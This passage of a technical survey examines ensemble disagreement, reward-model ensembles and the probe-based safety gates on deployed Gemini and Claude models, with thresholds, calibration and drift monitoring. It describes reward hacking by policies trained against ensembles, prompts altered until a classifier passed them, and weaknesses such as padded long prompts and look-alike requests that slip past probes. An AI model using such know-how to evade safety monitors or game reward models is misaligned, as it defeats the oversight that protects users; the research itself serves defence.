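A second check estimated the avoidable error in each context by comparing the members with a larger reference model. The visible share again grew with size overall. However, this test doesn't count mistakes that the reference model shares with the members, so any such mistakes make the visible share look larger than it is.

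### How shared training reduces diversity

Training several language models from scratch takes a lot of computation, so an engineer might train one model most of the way and then continue it several times with the data in different orders. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this on their own small models. If the copies share a fraction b/T of the training, the share of visible error lost, compared with fully separate training, is about

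0.857 × (b/T)^0.445.

Copies that separate halfway through training lose about 63% of the visible error. Visible error behaves like a variance, so the member spread drops by about 39%. The formula can't hold to the end of training, because it gives a loss of 86% for copies that share all their training, and identical copies must lose 100%. The latest separation point in the experiment was 62.5% of the way through.

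Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a trained model and trains only a small set of added weights, leaves even less error visible. Pairs of models made this way had a quarter to half as much visible error as pairs that separated at the same point and continued to train all their weights.

Different starting values and data orders add little diversity if the models have already shared most of their training. Rewarding members for disagreeing is a poor substitute. When researchers added such a reward to the training objective, disagreement rose, but the individual members became less accurate, which largely cancelled the benefit.

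The visible error was higher on chess games, chemical formulas, folk tunes and formal proofs than on ordinary web text, so disagreement reacts to unusual material. However, a rise in disagreement doesn't show how much the shared error has risen.

### Is disagreement a measure of ignorance?

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, argues that disagreement among ensemble members depends more on how they were trained than on what they don't know. The argument starts from a problem with two kinds of input. The training data are all of the first kind, and their labels are coin flips. A hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, determines the labels of the second kind. No amount of data of the first kind reveals the bit, but a single example of the second kind with a noise-free label does.

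Young's first theorem on ensembles has three main assumptions:

1. The models are able to represent the best possible prediction given the available data.
2. No other prediction has an equally low expected loss.
3. With enough training, every random seed leads to that prediction.

Under these assumptions, disagreement shrinks to zero for every ensemble size, while the uncertainty about the hidden bit stays the same. The theorem covers any bounded, continuous measure of disagreement that is zero when the members agree, including variance and mutual information. In the example, the best prediction for the second kind of input is 0.5, so all the members learn to predict 0.5.

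Young confirmed this with ensembles of eight small networks on a version with 10% label noise. The true mutual information between the hidden bit and the label was 0.368 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The ensemble's estimate fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end.

A gate might still stop such an input. With the review costs used for toxic comments, it would send an input with a score of 0.5 to a person. But an engineer deciding whether to collect a new kind of data could no longer tell whether the score reflects missing knowledge or noise.

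The assumptions best fit models that train on many related problems and receive feedback on the second kind of input, because that feedback teaches them to answer 0.5. An ordinary safety classifier trains once on a fixed data set and gets no feedback on inputs unlike that data, so nothing forces its members to agree on them.

Young's second theorem covers a simple version of this case, a linear model with more weights than training examples. Training adjusts the weights only in the directions that the training inputs cover, and the other weights keep their random starting values. The variance of the members' predictions for an input x is then

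α² × (length of the part of x outside those directions)²,

where α is the standard deviation of the starting weights. If the true weights vary with standard deviation τ, the correct variance is the same expression with τ in place of α. Doubling α doubles the member spread, although the data are no less informative.

Yet the two variances differ only by a constant factor, so in this model the spread ranks inputs perfectly, and conformal calibration would correct for the factor. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against using the spread to measure the amount of ignorance, but it doesn't rule out using it as an alarm with a calibrated threshold.

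Young places practical ensembles between the two extremes because their training is finite and engineers tune the starting weights and often stop training early. The language model results suggest the same. Those models were too limited to represent the best possible prediction, so the first assumption failed. In the researchers' own small models, disagreement leveled off after a moderate amount of training data instead of falling to zero.

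### Reward models that make the same mistakes

A 2023 experiment compared separate and shared training in reward models, which predict how much people would like a response. Developers use these scores to train a language model, which may then learn to produce responses that score well without being good. Researchers call this reward hacking. An ensemble of reward models should help if its members make different mistakes.

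Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, with different random seeds. They then fine-tuned each version five times as a reward model, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. They could then compare five-member ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ones whose members shared pretraining and differed only in the fine-tuning seed.

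All 25 models were about equally accurate on familiar data. But when choosing the best of 16 responses, two models with separate pretraining disagreed more than half the time on two of the three tasks.

On a summarisation task, the largest reward models were used to select the best of several summaries, and a still larger reward model compared the selected summary with one from the original language model. The selected summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. Subtracting the member spread from the average usually made little difference, so most of the benefit came from averaging diverse members, not from penalising disagreement.

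Ensemble members shared many errors even when they were pretrained separately. After a chat model was trained to score well with such an ensemble, about half its answers were lists, compared with roughly 8% of the answers in the human preference data. Rewarding quality doubled the length of summaries, while rewarding factual accuracy shortened them and removed many of their numbers. All members of the ensembles gave higher scores to these changes, so disagreement gave no warning.

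Optimizing against an ensemble's average score selects for errors that its members share. A response gets a much higher average if all five members overrate it than if only one does. Someone searching for harmful inputs with a low average score would exploit a safety classifier ensemble in the same way.

Using members from different developers doesn't eliminate shared errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it with the average judgement of four language models from different families. Accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward kept rising. One of the four judges was the model in training, so the ensemble was less independent than it could have been. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) mathematically separates the errors into a part specific to each judge and a part common to all, and concludes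 that disagreement is informative only about the judge-specific part.

### Unanimous wrong answers in radiology

*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 language models on 200 multiple-choice questions about radiology and combined some of them into four ensembles of three, which answered by majority vote. It counted how often all three members of an ensemble chose the same wrong answer, which it calls synchronized failure.

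In one condition, the models saw only the question and the answer options. In another, they also saw text retrieved from a radiology reference site. The percentages in the table are out of all 200 questions.

| Ensemble | Wrong, question only | Unanimously wrong, question only | Wrong, retrieved text | Unanimously wrong, retrieved text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-sized models, three developers | 13.5% | 4.5% | 14.0% | 5.5% |
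| Large models, three developers | 14.5% | 7.0% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| Three sizes of Qwen | 20.0% | 7.5% | 17.5% | 5.5% |
| Mixed sizes, three developers | 20.0% | 4.5% | 13.5% | 6.0% |

Synchronized failures, in which every member gave the same wrong answer, averaged 5.9% of questions when the models saw only the question and 6.5% when they also saw retrieved text. If three models were independently wrong on 20% of questions each and chose at random among three wrong options, they would all give the same wrong answer on only about 0.1% of questions. Referring questions to a doctor only when the members disagreed would have missed between 23% and 69% of the ensembles' wrong answers, depending on the ensemble and condition.

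The 69% figure is for the large models with retrieved text, so using capable models from different developers did not prevent shared mistakes. But the differences between ensembles may be due to chance. A rate of 9.0% is 18 of 200 questions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 14%.

Retrieval can make errors more correlated, because all the models received the same text for each question and a misleading passage could mislead all of them. Synchronized failures fell to 2% or less in at least three of the four ensembles when the models saw, in place of the retrieved text, a doctor's explanation supporting the correct answer, with one distracting sentence added. That isn't a realistic remedy, since the doctor who wrote the explanation already knew the answer.

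On average, the ensembles were slightly less accurate than their best member. Adding members would not have helped with the hardest cases. All 34 models got the same question wrong, and 33 of them chose an option that a radiologist had labelled as likely to cause meaningful harm.

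## Safety classifiers on deployed language models

The radiology ensembles ran three language models on every question. Running even one extra model on every message is hardly practical for a company whose chatbot receives millions of messages a day, so its gate needs a signal that takes almost no extra compute on most traffic. Two papers from January 2026 describe such gates, one from Google DeepMind for its Gemini models and one from Anthropic for its Claude models. Both gates begin with an activation probe, and neither uses member spread or the standard error to raise an alarm.

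### Activation probes

At every token, each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. An activation probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The logistic function turns this sum, called the logit, into a probability.

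The model already computes its activations to reply, so the probe adds only its own few calculations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a linear probe on all layers of a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many. But a probe fits the activations of one particular model, so each new model needs a new probe and a new threshold.

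### A probe with a larger model in reserve

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They then combined a probe with a language model in a cascade:

1. Run the probe on every prompt.
2. If the score is at or below a lower threshold, treat the prompt as harmless. If it is at or above an upper threshold, flag it.
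3. If the score is in between, give the prompt to a language model with instructions to classify it, and use that verdict.

A cascade that passed about 8% of prompts from the probe to a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. The cascade passes a prompt on when a single score falls in the middle range, so it responds to outcome uncertainty. This range works like the review range for toxic comments, except that the reviewer is a model.

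The researchers could have used member spread, because they trained each type of probe from 100 random seeds. The results varied considerably between seeds, especially for non-linear probes, but the researchers kept only the seed with the lowest validation error. Choosing the best seed over the median one lowered the test error by 0.8 percentage points on average, and by only 0.3 points for the median type of probe. Using a better type of probe lowered it by 3.9 points.

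The table compares their selected probe with three Gemini models that classified every prompt themselves.

| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary prompts | False alarms, harmless security questions | Missed, single harmful prompts | Missed, harmful conversations | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 26.3% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.7% | 25.5% | 11.4% | 27.4% | 3.71% |
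| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 13.5% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 16.0% | 20.9% | 2.21% |

The weighted error also covers test sets that the table leaves out. It counts the false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as a miss rate, because harmful prompts are very rare. Even so, if one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, a single miss counts about 1,000 times as much as a single false alarm.

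The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models. A cascade that costs about one fiftieth as much to run as Flash beat Flash alone. However, the error bars are wide, most of the cascades' confidence intervals overlap, and the researchers advise caution about the apparent ranking. They also used the test data to choose the best share of prompts to pass on. The paper claims in one place that a probe outperformed all the language models, but in its table Flash and Pro have lower weighted errors than every probe.

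Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes Google has deployed with Gemini, but they do not say that Google uses this cascade.

### Two scores in one average

Anthropic's gate watches for exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The version that Cunningham and colleagues tested on real traffic guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 and worked as follows:

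1. A linear probe on the model's activations scores the exchange continuously while the model writes its reply.
2. If the score exceeds a threshold, a second classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the exchange.
3. The gate combines the two logits as 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier, and refuses if the result is too high.

A false alarm from the probe only uses some extra computation, so its threshold can be low. From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system in shadow mode, scoring real traffic without affecting the replies. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the full system would have refused 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of what it received. The 0.05% includes justified refusals, so the false-alarm rate must be somewhat lower.

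The paper contrasts this figure with the 0.38% reported for an earlier system, though its table includes two intermediate versions that are closer comparisons. They refused 0.038% and 0.036% of traffic, slightly less than the final version, but needed about 40 and 8 times as much computation, respectively.

For exchanges that reach the second stage, the probe and the classifier form an ensemble of two, and the gate acts on their averaged score. Suppose the probe gives a probability of 0.95 and the classifier gives 0.05. Their logits are 2.94 and −2.94, the weighted average is 0.29, and the combined probability is 0.57. The result would be the same if both had given 0.57, so the gate responds to strong disagreement in the same way as to two uncertain scores that agree.

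If the probe gives 0.05, the classifier probably never runs, even if it would have given 0.95. An alarm on member spread would need both scores for every exchange, which would use up most of the compute the cascade saves. Measuring spread across several probes on the same activations would take less compute, but the probes would share many of their errors because they would share the activations and probably the training data.

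Cunningham and colleagues examined diversity as a reason for averaging. On a set of harmful exchanges, the rank correlation between the probe's scores and the Haiku classifier's was lower than that between the scores of two separate classifiers. Averaging the probe with the Haiku classifier also missed fewer harmful exchanges than averaging the two classifiers, although the researchers chose the weights using the test data. The probe was trained on the scores of another Claude-based classifier, so it is unlikely to be fully independent.

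### An average over tokens

Both systems also average a probe's logits over neighbouring tokens. This is easy to confuse with an ensemble average because the formula is the same, but the logits come from one model at different positions in a text. Their spread measures how the score changes along the text, not whether another model would give a similar score.

Cunningham and colleagues average their probe's logits over 16 tokens during training. If 15 tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 6, the average is −3.4, which gives a probability of 0.03, while the high token alone would give 0.998. The average gives a probability above 0.5 only when high logits persist. In use, the system instead keeps an exponential moving average, which combines the newest logit with the previous average in fixed proportions, so it needs to store only one number.

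Training needs a further adjustment because the labels describe whole exchanges, while the probe must score every token. A harmful and a harmless exchange may begin with the same innocent sentences, and ordinary training would push the probe's scores for those sentences towards 0.5. The researchers therefore weight the error at each position in proportion to the exponential of its averaged logit, so that positions the probe scores as harmless hardly count and confident false alarms count heavily.

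How a probe combines its token scores matters a lot for long prompts. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds on short prompts and then tested prompts padded with code. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Probe | Combination of token scores | Missed, long harmful prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Mean of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
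| Attention | Weighted mean of all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Linear | Highest exponential moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention with hard maximum | Highest single tokens | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Selected probe | Highest weighted mean over 10 tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Averaging token scores over the whole prompt gives a few harmful sentences too little weight when the rest is harmless code. Taking the maximum score detects them, but each additional token adds another chance of a spuriously high score, the same problem as with repeated significance tests. The selected probe averages scores over a short window of tokens and then takes the maximum of those averages.

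The standard error would not be useful here either. With 900,000 tokens, dividing the spread by the square root of the token count makes it almost 950 times smaller, so padding a prompt would keep the alarm from going off. The formula would also understate the uncertainty, because neighbouring tokens have related scores, like neighbouring months in the climate records.

### A thousand false alarms a day

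At a million requests a day, nearly all harmless, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces about 1,000 false alarms. If a reviewer spends three minutes on each, that is 50 hours of work a day. If the gate blocks flagged requests without review, it blocks about 1,000 legitimate requests a day. The selected Gemini probe, used alone, has a false-alarm rate of 0.7% and would raise about 7,000 false alarms a day.

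Suppose an engineer adds a second alarm on member spread, also with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and the gate stops a request if either alarm flags it. The gate then stops 1,000 requests by mistake if the two alarms' false alarms always coincide, 2,000 if they never do, and 1,999 if they are independent. To stay within 1,000 without relying on overlap, the engineer has to halve each alarm's false-alarm rate, which makes the original alarm miss more of the requests it should catch.

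The fair comparison is with lowering the threshold on the averaged score until it adds the same number of false alarms. The figures below are invented and assume a day with 100 unsafe requests among the million.

| Gate | False alarms | Unsafe requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged score, strict threshold | 500 | 60 |
| Averaged score, middle threshold | 1,000 | 70 |
| Averaged score, low threshold | 2,000 | 78 |
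| Middle threshold or spread alarm | up to 2,000 | 70 + k |

Here k is the number of unsafe requests that only the spread alarm catches. If the spread alarm adds another 1,000 false alarms, k must exceed 8 for it to be better than lowering the score alarm's threshold. If the total number of false alarms must stay at 1,000, the score alarm moves to its strict threshold and loses 10 catches, so the spread alarm must catch more than 10 of the 40 unsafe requests it then misses.

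k also has a minimum that does not depend on the alternative. With the losses used for toxic comments, 100 for a miss and 1 for a review, 1,000 useless reviews are as bad as about ten misses, so k must be at least 11, or slightly more than 1% of the extra alarms. An engineer can estimate this share by labelling the requests on which only the spread alarm sounds, but small counts are imprecise. Ten unsafe requests among 1,000 are compatible with a long-run rate of about 5 to 18 per 1,000.

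*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) reports the closest test of such an alarm among these sources, though in a research experiment rather than a system in use. The alarm goes off when two classifiers' scores differ by more than they do on 95% of ordinary inputs. With two members, the spread is the difference divided by √2, so this is an alarm on member spread. It was tested on 49 harmful prompts that had been altered until the first classifier passed them, and it caught up to 46, depending on the second classifier.

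That is a strong result for deliberate evasion of a single classifier when the other members have not been targeted. But by construction the alarm also sounds on about 5% of ordinary inputs, which is 50,000 false alarms a day at a million requests a day. Leong also tried a general-purpose language model as the second classifier, with an alarm whenever it scored a prompt as unsafe and the first classifier did not. This version caught 41 of the 49 and had a false-alarm rate of 0.7%, or 7,000 a day. It does not need a measure of disagreement, since a gate that blocks any prompt either classifier scores as unsafe would make the same decisions.

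### The same topic, a different request

A false-alarm budget holds only for the kind of traffic engineers measured it on. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested linear probes on pairs of requests that share a topic and similar wording but are for different tasks. For example, a request to analyse a malicious program after a break-in uses much the same vocabulary as a request to adapt it for another break-in.

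For each of five open models, Schwarz trained a probe on 100 clearly harmful and 100 everyday requests, and set the threshold at the score that 95% of another 100 harmful requests exceeded. The probe and threshold then stayed fixed for tests on 70 matched pairs and on XSTest, a collection of 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones on the surface.

| Model | Harmful requests caught, of 70 | Harmless partners blocked, of 70 | XSTest prompts blocked, of 250 |
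|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70 | 69 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 69 | 69 | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 66 | 57 | 0 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 70 | 68 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 66 | 48 | 0 |

An engineer who checked only XSTest would expect a false-alarm rate of at most about 1%. If 0.2% of a million daily requests (2,000) were legitimate work on such topics, the Llama probe would block about 1,970 of them, nearly twice the total budget of 1,000 false alarms.

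Part of the error comes from the threshold. The harmful request scored higher than its harmless partner in 83% to 93% of pairs, but many harmless requests scored higher than harmful requests from other pairs. Even with thresholds refitted on matched pairs, the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate was 23% to 33%. Other kinds of probe trained on the same broad data erred in the opposite direction, blocking at most 21% of the harmless partners but catching only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests. One of these probes averaged three networks with different seeds, but averaging did not fix the problem.

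Training on matched pairs helped far more. For the three models tested this way, the average error fell to between 4% and 11%. The activations therefore contain the distinction, but the probes had not learned it from the broad training data. Kramár and colleagues included harmless security questions in their training data, and their selected probe flagged only 6.7% of new ones, though their test was different and perhaps easier.

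Schwarz's study has a single author, language models wrote the pairs, and two of the five models were altered to refuse less. The exact percentages may not carry over to a commercial gate. But three further sets of pairs gave similar results, with 47% to 100% of harmless partners blocked.

### Confidence that depends on the mix of traffic

Thresholds that weigh false alarms against misses need calibrated scores, and the scores of language models used as moderators are often too extreme. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose models on about 1,400 items from seven safety collections. It grouped their decisions by stated confidence, compared each group's confidence with its accuracy, and averaged the gaps. All six models were overconfident, with average gaps from about 0.13 to 0.37.

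Temperature scaling is a simple correction that divides every logit by one number, the temperature, fitted on labelled data. It reduced the gaps by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. With a temperature of 3, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.82 and a score of 0.05 becomes 0.27. The order of the inputs stays the same, and so do all decisions made at a threshold of 0.5. Safety gates rarely use that threshold, however, so the correction can change what they block. For example, a gate that blocks at 0.20 would have allowed the input that scored 0.05 before the correction, but blocks it afterwards.

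Good calibration also does not show which errors a model makes. Of the five models Hu ranks, OLMo had the smallest calibration gap but missed 54% of harmful items. Llama 3.1 had the largest gap and flagged 85% of harmless items. Four classifiers built for moderation raised fewer false alarms and were better calibrated than the general-purpose models, but several missed more harmful content of kinds their documentation does not cover.

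Special-purpose classifiers can still be overconfident. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports an average gap of 0.138 for Qwen3Guard, an existing moderation model, and 0.088 for the paper's own model. The paper's model estimates how probable the text would be if it were unsafe and how probable if it were safe, and uses the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities as its logit. It makes each estimate by hiding random parts of the text and averaging over several such samples. More samples make the average more precise, as more noisy copies do in randomized smoothing, but they are not additional ensemble members.

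Turning this logit into a probability requires an assumption about how common unsafe text is, and Lek and colleagues assume that half of all texts are unsafe. About half of Hu's test items are also harmful. Unsafe requests are much rarer in real traffic. If one request in 10,000 is unsafe, the logit must drop by 9.2, which turns a score of 0.80 into 0.0004. This correction assumes that safe and unsafe requests each look the same as in the test, which may not be true. A gate that applied the cost rule to uncorrected scores would send far too many requests to review. Calibrating on a sample of real traffic would fix this, but it requires many labels because so few requests are unsafe.

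### Thresholds for a reply in progress

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) set a threshold for a gate that checks a reply repeatedly while the model writes it. After each step, a separate classifier estimates how likely the reply is to be safe, and the alarm sounds the first time the estimate falls below the threshold. They calibrate the threshold with the conformal method described for robots, using one result per safe reply, so it already allows for the repeated checks.

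A production limit of 0.1% requires far more data than the robots' limit of 5%. The same formula calls for at least 999 safe replies, and with exactly 999, none can trigger an alarm. Schirmer and colleagues also offer a stricter version, whose guarantee holds for nearly every calibration set rather than only on average. At 95% confidence, it would need about 3,000 safe replies with no alarms.

The simple rule generally kept false alarms within the limit and flagged bad replies earlier than more elaborate sequential tests did. On wrong answers to mathematics problems, it raised the alarm about halfway through the answer. It caught nearly all harmful replies when used with a classifier trained for the particular dataset, but less than 80% in a set of conversations between testers and a language model when used with Llama Guard, a general moderation model. The generating model's own token probabilities,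 which require no extra computation, worked even less well. On the mathematics problems, with about 30% false alarms allowed, they caught about half of the wrong answers, while a separate classifier caught more than 90%.

### Noticing that the traffic has changed

Because these thresholds depend on the traffic, engineers need to notice when the traffic changes. In Leong's main experiments, a monitor compares a classifier's latest 100 scores with 100 earlier ones and finds the largest gap between the two distributions. This requires no labels. If 90% of the earlier scores were below 0.1 but only 60% of the latest are, the gap is at least 0.30. An alarm applies to the stream of scores as a whole and does not identify any single request as unsafe.

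In tests with four classifiers and five kinds of new text, every changed stream eventually set off the alarm. In 87% of the 800 trials, the alarm came after the change and an unchanged control stream did not set it off. The alarm took about 40 requests on average. These changes were easy to detect because the streams switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. When only part of the stream was harmful, the monitor detected the harmful prompts reliably once they made up about 20% of requests. In a simulation, other detectors did so at 4%. If unsafe requests rose tenfold from one in 10,000, they would still make up only 0.1% of requests, far below both levels.

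Variety in harmless traffic is a more immediate problem. Leong calibrated the monitor on one collection of harmless prompts and then mixed in general conversation, program code and creative writing. The share of harmless streams that set off the alarm rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, even though Leong had removed every prompt that the classifier scored as unsafe, including 62% of the creative writing. Recalibrating the monitor on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

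Repairing the classifier's thresholds after a real change is harder. Leong tried to repair them without new labels by giving more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new traffic. This barely helped three of the four classifiers. Their activations contain so many numbers that a simple model could separate old from new traffic perfectly, so no calibration case resembled the new traffic and all received the same minimum weight. Compressing the activations to 32 numbers helped on the one kind of change where Leong tested it. For Llama Guard, the share of prediction sets containing the right label rose from 55.5% to 88.5%. But all the calibration cases were harmless and all the new ones harmful, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a change in wording from that of a change in the share of unsafe requests. Leong presents the repair as a heuristic without a guarantee, in a single-author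 preprint that corrects nineteen points in its previous version. After such an alarm, an engineer would do better to label a sample of the new traffic and reset the threshold.
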